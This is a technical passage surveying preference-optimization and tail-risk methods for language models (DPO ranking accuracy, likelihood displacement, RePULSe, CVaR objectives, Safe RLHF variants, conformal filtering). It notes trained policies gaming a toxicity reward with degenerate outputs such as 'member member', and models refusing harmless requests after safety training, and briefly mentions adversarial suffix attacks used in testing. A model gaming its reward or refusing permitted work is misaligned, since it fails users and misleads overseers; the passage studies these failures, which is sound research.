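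Perfect training might make the good response more likely than the bad one, depending on β. Suppose the bad response starts out 500 times as likely as the good one, and 75% of people prefer the good one. The exact solution multiplies the good response's odds against the bad one by 3^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 59,000, so the good response ends up about 118 times as likely as the bad one. With β = 1, the multiplier is only 3, so the bad response is still about 167 times as likely as the good one.

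Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the best ranking accuracy four open models could have reached. Without a correction for length, the median over a range of β was 93–99%, compared with the actual accuracy of 40–42% reported earlier. The ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty and a few raters can agree by chance. Even so, the objective's optimum alone can't explain such a large gap.

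Most of the gap seems to arise because training stops long before the optimum. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, they tracked the training pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. By the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of them. The loss had fallen mainly because the margins widened in pairs that were already in the right order.

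Training for longer isn't a simple remedy. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A policy can therefore get better at ranking other models' answers while its own answers get worse.

In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) tried to correct more of the misordered pairs. Their loss requires a larger lead from pairs that lag behind the batch average and adds nothing to the requirement for the rest. They built it on SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, starting from the base model. RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognize the better of two similar answers. The better answer also has the better style in the easy pairs, but has the worse style in the hard pairs. The last column is the length-corrected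 win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | UltraFeedback | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 64.7% | 18.2% |
| SimPO | 87.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 78.1% | 22.0% |
| AMaPO | 87.8% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 77.3% | 26.4% |

Ranking accuracy is higher than in the 2024 measurements on some data, but none of the methods averaged above 59% on RM-Bench with any of the four starting models. On the hard pairs, all three methods usually favored the worse answer, which had the better style. AMaPO had a clearly higher win rate than SimPO despite slightly lower accuracy on UltraFeedback, so ranking accuracy and win rate are only loosely related.

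These figures may not be comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by likelihood but treat it as equivalent to the order of each method's own scores. For SimPO and AMaPO, the two are equivalent only if the responses are equally long. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 scores higher than one of 50 tokens with an average of −1.5, but it is far less likely as a whole.

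### When the preferred response loses probability too

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The preferred response is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss has fallen, but 0.149 of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

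They first produced it in a simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred | Different answers that gained |
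|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None of note; other forms of "yes" gained |

In the first two rows, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say yes. Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model scores possible next tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, and each token z has a vector W(z). The inner product of h and W(z) is the token's score, or logit. For a single pair, DPO moves h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected), which raises the logits most for tokens whose vectors point in that direction.

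Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how affirmative a token is and one for how ordinary it is as a reply. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by 0 and that of "Yes" by +2. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens because subtracting the vectors removes most of what "No" and "Never" share, which is that both are negative replies.

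For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors h that the model computes along the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

A high score predicts displacement. The team sorted UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the list. Preferred responses gained probability in the sets with low scores, and lost more of it the higher the score was. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the loss, though earlier researchers had suspected it as a cause.

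Razin and colleagues also used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had the models write two answers to each request, then trained each model to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. Both answers in such a pair are good, as with "No" and "Never", so a developer who trained only on good-bad pairs would have left it out. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals, and low-scoring pairs tended to have one refusal and one harmful answer. Adding a term that directly rewards the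 preferred response's likelihood also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. The harm here came largely from ranking good answers against each other, so a stricter separation of good from bad would have helped.

These models are small and old, and DPO often improves general helpfulness, so much displacement is probably benign. But *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test prompts as well as training data, and *ACPO* (2026) reports it in models that read images, where the preferred answers' implicit rewards rose briefly and then fell. Displacement is more dangerous in mathematics because few responses are correct (*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, 2026), so probability that leaves a correct solution will usually end up on a wrong one.

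Researchers have proposed several remedies besides filtering. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the drop in probability to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and reduces the drop with an extra penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of distance from the reference model. DPO's measure comes from the function t log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. That function is lowest at t ≈ 0.37. The paper's theory predicts less displacement if this minimum is closer to 1, and its method puts the minimum at exactly 1.

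*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that responses missing from DPO's data provide no preference signal, and none of these remedies changes that. Training on other responses can still change the probabilities of the missing ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

### A theorem that ties AUC to the policy

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) proves what seems to be the opposite, that a policy whose AUC is close enough to the best possible value must be close to the best policy. The best policy here has the highest average true reward of any policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Kallus assumes that the chance of one response beating another rises with the difference in their true rewards, but the exact curve can be unknown, whereas DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry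 curve.

His AUC evaluates two separate comparisons together, rather than single responses. Each comparison has a winner and a loser, and its lead is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. If the unknown curve is symmetric, the two comparisons count as correct when their leads add up to more than zero, and as half correct when the sum is zero. Leads of 3 and −1 are therefore correct, while leads of 1 and −3 are wrong. The usual pairwise accuracy is 50% in both cases because it depends only on the sign of each lead.

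This AUC over pairs of pairs therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and a policy's implicit rewards are 0, 9 and 10. The policy ranks the responses correctly. But the true gap between the top two is larger than the gap between the bottom two, and the policy reverses this, so with enough noisy comparisons its AUC over pairs of pairs is below the best possible value.

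A policy reaches the best value only if its gaps are in the same order as the true gaps, so each true gap must equal m(u), where u is the policy's gap and m is an increasing function. The gap from the first response to the third is the sum of the two gaps between neighbors, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the responses are varied enough, m must then be multiplication by a constant. The implicit rewards therefore match the true rewards except for scale and a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels, and the KL limit fixes the scale.

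Kallus then shows that near-optimal AUC is nearly as good. Once the shortfall in AUC is small enough, it is at least a constant times the squared error in the gaps, after the best rescaling. A second theorem bounds the policy's error by a constant times the error in the implicit rewards. Together they give

policy error ≤ C · √(best AUC − policy's AUC).

Cutting the shortfall to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth.

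The theorem relies on strong assumptions. One true reward has to account for everyone's preferences, and the model has to be able to represent the best policy exactly. The comparisons have to cover every response the reference model can write, which they do if both responses come from that model. Whenever a policy's gaps nearly determine the true gaps, the two also have to be nearly proportional. Every response the reference model can produce must have at least some minimum probability ε. For a response of 100 tokens with an average probability of one half each, ε is at most about 10^(−30). The theorem gives no value for C, which could be enormous for long texts.

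Even if all this holds, the result guarantees only closeness to the best policy the KL limit allows, and that policy may itself often give bad responses. If the reference model gives a bad response half the time and the KL limit is 0.1, every permitted policy gives one at least about 28% of the time. The error also sums differences in probability across all responses, so a small error still allows a large relative change in the probability of a rare response. On a single prompt, an error of 0.001 could raise a response's probability from one in 50,000 to about one in 1,900.

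The theorem covers the exact AUC, which isn't practical to train on. Kallus notes that when a logistic loss replaces it, the general bound on policy error shrinks only with the fourth root of the excess loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a sixteenth. He tested the logistic loss on Qwen3-0.6B with 5,000 prompts and simulated preferences. It did about as well as DPO when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry curve and did better when they didn't. He ran the test four times and measured average reward, which doesn't show how often the model wrote bad responses.

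### Why reinforcement learning stalls on rare responses

Reinforcement learning avoids one of DPO's problems because it samples from the current policy. If training moves probability to a new kind of bad answer, that answer soon appears among the samples and gets a low reward. But an update directly lowers a response's probability only when the policy has sampled that response. As a bad response becomes rarer, it gets fewer direct updates, and any further decline depends more on changes to other responses.

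A simple case shows how slow this is. Suppose a policy can give only two responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0 and probability p. Under the simplified training described earlier, where each logit changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − V), p falls at a rate of about 2p² once it is small. Each further tenfold reduction in p then takes about ten times as long as the one before. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 units of training time, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 4,500.

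This calculation uses average updates. In practice the updates are also erratic, because most groups of samples contain no rare bad response at all.

### Searching for bad responses with a second model

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe that looks for bad responses instead of waiting for them. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to write responses that have low rewards but that the policy might still produce. The ideal distribution for the proposal, called the target, is proportional to

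π(y) · e^(−c · r(y)),

where a larger constant c puts more weight on low rewards. This mirrors the solution of the KL-penalized objective, with the sign of the reward reversed. In the two-response case with c = 10, a bad response that the policy gives once in 10,000 times makes up about 69% of the target.

At each step, the proposal writes several responses to a prompt. The method weights each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, which partly corrects for an imperfect proposal. It uses the weighted responses to improve the proposal, with a loss that penalizes it for missing any kind of response in the target. A second set of samples, from the policy itself, provides the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The policy then minimizes

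ordinary loss + α · (average of log π(y) over the target).

The second term pushes down the probability of the bad responses that the proposal finds. In the two-response case, with α = 0.1 and a perfect proposal, the bad response's probability would fall from 1% to 0.1% in about 12 units of time instead of 450, and from 0.1% to 0.01% in about 14 instead of 4,500.

Zhao and colleagues first applied ordinary reinforcement learning updates to the proposal's samples, with the samples' average reward as the baseline. This worked badly because nearly all of the samples were bad. Ranking them against each other raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the policy soon learned to write them. Lowering the probability of all the bad samples avoided this problem.

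Their toy test used DistilGPT2, a very small model, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The only prompt was "This man is a", and the model could add at most two tokens. A response was bad if it contained any token from a short list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the team could calculate the total probability of bad responses exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly, then made little further progress. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, at almost the same average reward. However, that reward was a poor guide to quality, since typical outputs of the trained policy included "member member".

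The larger experiments used a KL penalty and 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold that the team set by reading examples.

| | SmolLM | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual reward range | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad if reward is below | −5 | −7 |
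| Test samples per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both experiments, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average KL-penalized reward and the share of bad responses, though with SmolLM it did so only at the lowest rates of bad responses. RePULSe also did better than a version that used the policy as its own proposal, which is evidence that the learned proposal matters. Zhao and colleagues show that this version amounts to lowering the rewards of bad responses still further, and it stalls for the same reason as ordinary training.

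The team repeated the comparison using the average reward of the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama's. They chose these fractions to match the thresholds, so bad responses probably made up about the same fraction of each model's output. At 0.01%, a sample of 50,000 contains about five bad responses, so the team needed ten training runs to compare the methods.

RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. For ten harmful prompts, the team searched for a ten-token suffix that would draw out a harmful answer, then sampled 1,000 responses to each. The attack counted as a success if at least one response was bad. RePULSe lowered the success rate, but ten prompts are too few to estimate by how much.

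Each RePULSe training step takes about twice as much computation because two models have to generate samples. Zhao and colleagues compensated by giving the other methods twice as many policy updates. RePULSe still performed better, but mainly because the policies had nearly stopped improving. With a weaker KL penalty, the policies could still improve a lot, and RePULSe did much worse than methods given twice as many updates. Developers would therefore do better to use RePULSe late in training.

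The method may also be harder to use on a well-trained model, which writes so few bad responses that the proposal has little to learn from. The proposal is a model trained to write harmful text, so a capable one would be dangerous if someone stole it. And because the reward model guides its search, the proposal isn't trained to find harmful responses that the reward model scores highly.

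## When some bad outputs are far worse than others

Lowering the total probability of bad responses still treats them all alike. By that measure, a policy that gives useless answers 2% of the time is worse than one that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time. Most developers would disagree, but a method that uses only the labels "good" and "bad" can't distinguish useless answers from dangerous ones.

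### What two labels leave out

In the mould example, suppose a reward model raises one of the two lowest-ranked responses to just above the vinegar answer. AUC falls from 5/6 to 4/6 whether that response is the bleach-and-ammonia recipe or the remarks on tiling. The p-norm push also rises by the same amount in either case, and the infinite push stays at 1/2. If the recipe keeps its original score, neither AUC nor a top-weighted objective counts a ranking mistake involving it. A top-weighted objective gives the recipe priority only if the recipe scores high, and would give the remarks on tiling the same priority at the same score.

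In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) argue that safety isn't simply binary, and they sort harmful answers into three levels. Minor harm is short-lived, affects individuals and can be repaired without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires help from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair. Their dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, including severity levels for the unsafe ones, which are lost if a developer reduces the labels to "safe" and "unsafe".

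### When every sampled response is harmful

Relative labels also discard information about whether any response is acceptable. Suppose a user asks how to make a poison gas, and four sampled answers have rewards of −10, −10, −10 and −2. A split at the mean, as in W-MPO, puts the last answer in the good set because its reward is above the mean of −8. GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73. Both methods raise the probability of a harmful answer because the others are worse.

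Picking the best and worst responses has the same effect. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training in which a judge model scores four sampled responses from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring one becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

Rewarding the least bad answer does no lasting harm if better answers appear often enough to replace it. But if the policy refuses a harmful request only 1% of the time, about 96% of groups of four answers contain no refusal, so most training steps teach the policy to prefer one harmful answer over another.

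One remedy is to also judge whether each response is safe on its own. SafeDPO, as described in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), discards a pair if both responses are unsafe and reverses the preference if only the preferred response is unsafe. It also requires a larger margin when one response is safe and the other isn't, though *BSO* (2026) points out that this margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the underlying objective. SafeDPO stops training from rewarding harmful answers, but discarding unsafe pairs leaves little to learn from. With a 1% refusal rate, it removes 98% of randomly drawn pairs, including every comparison between a mildly harmful answer and a severely harmful one.

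Developers can instead bring in a safe response from elsewhere. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), the preferred responses come from a safer version of the model and the rejected ones from the original. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources of refusals. Refusals written by people were so unlike the model's own writing that training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals the model wrote itself, following a special instruction, didn't have these side effects.

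### Several classes and a cost for each pair

A ranking objective can account for severity if it has more than two classes. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AUC for ordered classes in which each pair of classes has its own weight. A pair of responses adds the weight for its classes when the response from the better class scores higher, and half that weight when the two tie. Ranking a dangerous response above a good one can then lower the AUC ten times as much as ranking a useless response above it.

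Extra classes without suitable costs may not change the ranking. Suppose labelers call one kind of cleaning advice good 70% of the time, useless 10% and dangerous 20%. They call another kind good 60% of the time and useless 40%, but never dangerous. With two labels, the first kind ranks higher because 0.7 is more than 0.6. With three classes, the best score is any increasing function of

(c_ud · P(useless) + c_gd · P(good)) / (c_gd · P(dangerous) + c_gu · P(useless)),

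where c_gd is the cost of misordering a good and a dangerous response, and the other costs follow the same pattern. If all costs are 1, the ratio is 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7 for the first kind and 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 for the second, so the risky advice still ranks higher.

Now suppose a good response is worth 10, a useless one 9 and a dangerous one 0, and each cost is the difference between two values. The first kind of response has an expected value of 7.9 and a ratio of 7.9/2.1 ≈ 3.8. The second has an expected value of 9.6 and a ratio of 9.6/0.4 = 24, so the safe advice ranks higher. With costs of this form, the ratio always rises with expected value, so a developer who can put a value on each class only has to rank responses by expected value. Lukasik and colleagues note that with four or more classes and arbitrary costs, there is generally no such convenient formula.

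Other measures for ordered classes handle rare harm differently. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) describes one that measures how often the score correctly orders a set of responses, one drawn from each class. A rare class counts as much as a common one, but the measure doesn't account for how much worse one class is than another. Clémençon and Achab average AUC over every possible cutoff on a continuous quality scale, weighting each cutoff by how common responses of that quality are, so cutoffs within the worst 0.1% of responses get only 0.1% of the weight. Their measure also uses only the order of the quality values, so it is the same whether the worst response is worth −10 or −1,000.

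The DPO loss can also account for severity. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) treats the more helpful response in a pair as the preferred one and uses safety scores to set the margin by which it must lead. The margin is larger when the preferred response is much safer than the other, and smaller when it is less safe. A wide gap in safety therefore counts for more than a narrow one, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no label.

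### The bottom of the reward distribution

Even a perfect ranking by severity doesn't determine how often the policy produces severe responses. To find that out, a developer has to look at the rewards of the policy's own responses, especially the lowest ones. A tail-risk objective concentrates on these lowest-*reward* responses, whereas top-weighted objectives concentrate on the bad responses with the highest *scores*.

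The two are easy to confuse because both use CVaR. In the link with partial AUC, CVaR is the average of the largest ranking losses. Here, CVaR at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of the policy's responses.

Suppose 99% of policy A's responses have a reward of 1 and 1% have a reward of −10, while 90% of policy B's responses have a reward of 1 and 10% have a reward of −1. The worst 5% of A's responses are the 1% at −10 and 4% at 1, so their average reward, which is A's CVaR at 5%, is (0.01 · (−10) + 0.04 · 1)/0.05 = −1.2. The worst 5% of B's responses all have a reward of −1, so B's CVaR is −1.

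| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 1% | 10% |
| Mean reward | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| CVaR at 10% | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| CVaR at 1% | −10.0 | −1.0 |

Policy A has a better mean and a lower rate of bad responses, but policy B has a better CVaR at any level α below 5.5%. Which policy is safer by CVaR therefore depends on the choice of α.

The usual shorthand for CVaR, the average of all rewards at or below the α-quantile, goes wrong here because of ties. A's 5% quantile is 1, so that average takes in all of A's responses and gives 0.89. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also give a formula that handles ties correctly:

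CVaR = max over η of [ η − (1/α) · average of max(η − reward, 0) ].

For policy A with α = 0.05, the best η is 1, and the formula gives 1 − 20 · 0.01 · 11 = −1.2.

If the rewards measured harm accurately, the mean might be enough. With a reward of −20 for A's bad response, A's mean would be 0.79 and B would win on the mean as well. But comparisons between responses provide little information about the size of extreme harms. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that is 10 points worse wins about one comparison in 22,000, and one that is 1,000 points worse practically never wins, so no ordinary dataset could distinguish the two. CVaR at 5% gives the worst 5% of responses 20 times their weight in the mean, which offers some protection against a reward scale that understates the harm.

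### Training on the worst responses

The direct way to raise CVaR is to train on the worst responses in each batch. The standard method pushes each response whose reward R is below the batch's α-quantile q by an amount proportional to R − q. If α = 0.2 and the worst four responses in a batch of 20 have rewards of −10, −3, −2 and −1, then q is −1 and the pushes are proportional to −9, −2, −1 and 0, so none of the four responses is pushed up.

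Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, simplify this by keeping the lowest-reward responses from each batch and training on them with PPO, which compares each reward with a prediction. If PPO predicted −4 for each of these four responses, which is their average, it would push down the one at −10 and push up the other three, so the problem with relative labels can return. They start with whole batches and shrink the selection gradually, because a policy trained only on failures from the start might never learn what a successful response looks like.

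They tested the method on GPT-2, an old model with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone, whatever the tone of its opening. On the most negative openings among 5,000 test prompts, the average sentiment score was −0.44 with the risk-averse method and −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also reduced toxicity on the worst prompts in two other datasets. Its text was slightly less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 47.4 instead of 44.3. With the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the scores were −1.11 and −1.51 respectively, but that comparison comes from a single training run.

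These results show better average behavior on difficult prompts, but they don't show fewer rare failures on ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues target those failures more directly by calculating CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging. They also train a single policy that takes α as an input, so a developer can make the model more cautious in a medical service than in a story-writing tool without training another one. A small extra network, trained together with the policy, predicts the threshold η in the formula above.

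Their main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters and compared it with fixed-α versions of Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives CVaR, where higher is better, for the film-review task and a task about avoiding harmful answers.

| Policy | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
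| Trained for the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Takes α as an input | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On film reviews, training for the worst 10% improves the tail a lot and lowers the broader average by 0.10. The standard deviation across training runs was about 0.25, though, so the training may not really lower the average. On the harm task, it improves both. The policy that takes α as an input matches or beats both fixed policies, although a separate judge model slightly preferred policies trained separately for each level. These tails also cover a large share of responses, so a failure that happens once in 50,000 responses makes up only 0.01% of the worst 20%.

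### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Another family of methods measures harm separately from helpfulness. Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, so many very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter condition in a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance).

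Line up the responses of the trained policy and of the reference model from least to most harmful. The trained policy's costs dominate in the sense RAD needs if they are no higher at any position in the line: its median response is no more harmful than the reference model's median, its worst 1% no more harmful than the reference model's worst 1%, and so on. Writing Q(q) for the cost at position q, RAD requires

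∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_reference(q) − Q_policy(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The weights w(q) determine which positions count most. Equal weights relate to the average cost, while weighting only the most harmful end relates to CVaR.

This condition is weaker than true dominance because it counts improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. Suppose training lowers costs by 15 for 99% of the line and raises them by 1,000 for the worst 1%. The left side is 14.85 with equal weights and 12 with all the weight on the worst 5%. Both values satisfy the limit of κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the average cost over the worst 5% has risen by 188. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires such deteriorations to vanish, and they expect the deteriorations to approach zero as training converges.

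Qwen2.5-3B was trained three times with each set of weights. The cost model rated 55% of responses safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. With equal weights, RAD reached 92% (standard deviation 5 points), so the gain depends on the weights. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and a reward model rated its answers less helpful.

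The same cost model guided the training and scored these results, so an independent test is more informative. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time, tied 46.5% and lost 24.9%. The standard deviations on wins and losses were about 7 points, so the 3.7-point gap is too small to show a clear difference.

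### Controlling the tail without retraining

A developer can also leave the policy alone and filter its responses. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that an automatic score for harm is cheap but unreliable, and that human ratings are reliable but expensive. Their method chooses a cutoff on the cheap score:

1. For each of a set of test prompts, sample several responses and have people rate the harm in each.
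2. For each possible cutoff, find the worst human rating among the responses that would pass.
3. Estimate CVaR over these worst ratings, and add a safety margin for sampling error.
4. Starting from the strictest cutoff, loosen it for as long as the result stays below the chosen limit.

In use, the system applies rejection sampling with this cutoff. Given enough test prompts, CVaR stays within the limit with about 95% confidence, even if the automatic score is poor. A poor score makes the system slower because it has to reject more responses before one passes.

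Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B. They simulated the human ratings with a toxicity classifier and used a deliberately biased copy of it as the automatic score. On new prompts, average toxicity over the worst half, quarter and tenth of answers stayed within the limits. The method needed less computation when the two scores agreed more closely. The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the test set, so it may fail when users try to get around the filter. The toxicity scale also has a maximum, so the worst possible answer can't count for much more than a very rude one.

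### Caution, quality and refusals

A model can avoid terrible answers by refusing more requests. Suppose policy C refuses every request and earns a reward of 0 each time. Its CVaR at 5% is 0, which is better than that of A or B, but its mean reward is far lower than theirs. The filter has the same weakness, because refusals count as harmless and a system that refuses everything meets any limit. Tail-risk objectives therefore need a separate requirement for helpfulness, or a reward that treats needless refusals as failures.

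Unnecessary refusals are a problem for safety training in general. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on safety preferences and then tested them on harmless requests that sound dangerous. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much harder to misuse, but the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed lead, largely avoided these problems but made the models only slightly safer. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own loss keeps the probabilities of both responses close to the reference model's, and in their tests it made the models nearly as safe as DPO did, without the extra refusals. More caution therefore doesn't always mean less helpfulness, though the developer has to measure both.

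### Estimating rare harm

CVaR is much harder to estimate than a mean. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.035 for policy A's mean but about 0.69 for its CVaR at 5%, which is more than three times the gap between A and B. A test of that size would wrongly put A ahead about 46% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 48,000 responses, even though the severe failure here is as common as one in 100. Searching for low-reward responses with a second model, as RePULSe does, can find more of them, but the developer then has to correct for oversampling them.

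A larger sample doesn't help if the reward model misjudges the severe responses. If it gave A's dangerous answer a reward of 1, A's CVaR would be 1 at every level, and tail-risk training would have nothing to correct. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their severity labels detected 94% of unsafe answers but gave only 64% of severe ones the right level, and 29% of the answers it labelled severe were not severe. Tail-risk training depends on judging severity correctly, while ordinary training mostly depends on judging which of two typical answers is better.

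Liu and colleagues suggest that people could score several responses to each prompt and average the worst scores. This would avoid the reward model's errors, but only for harms those people see. They would have to read about 150,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 50,000.
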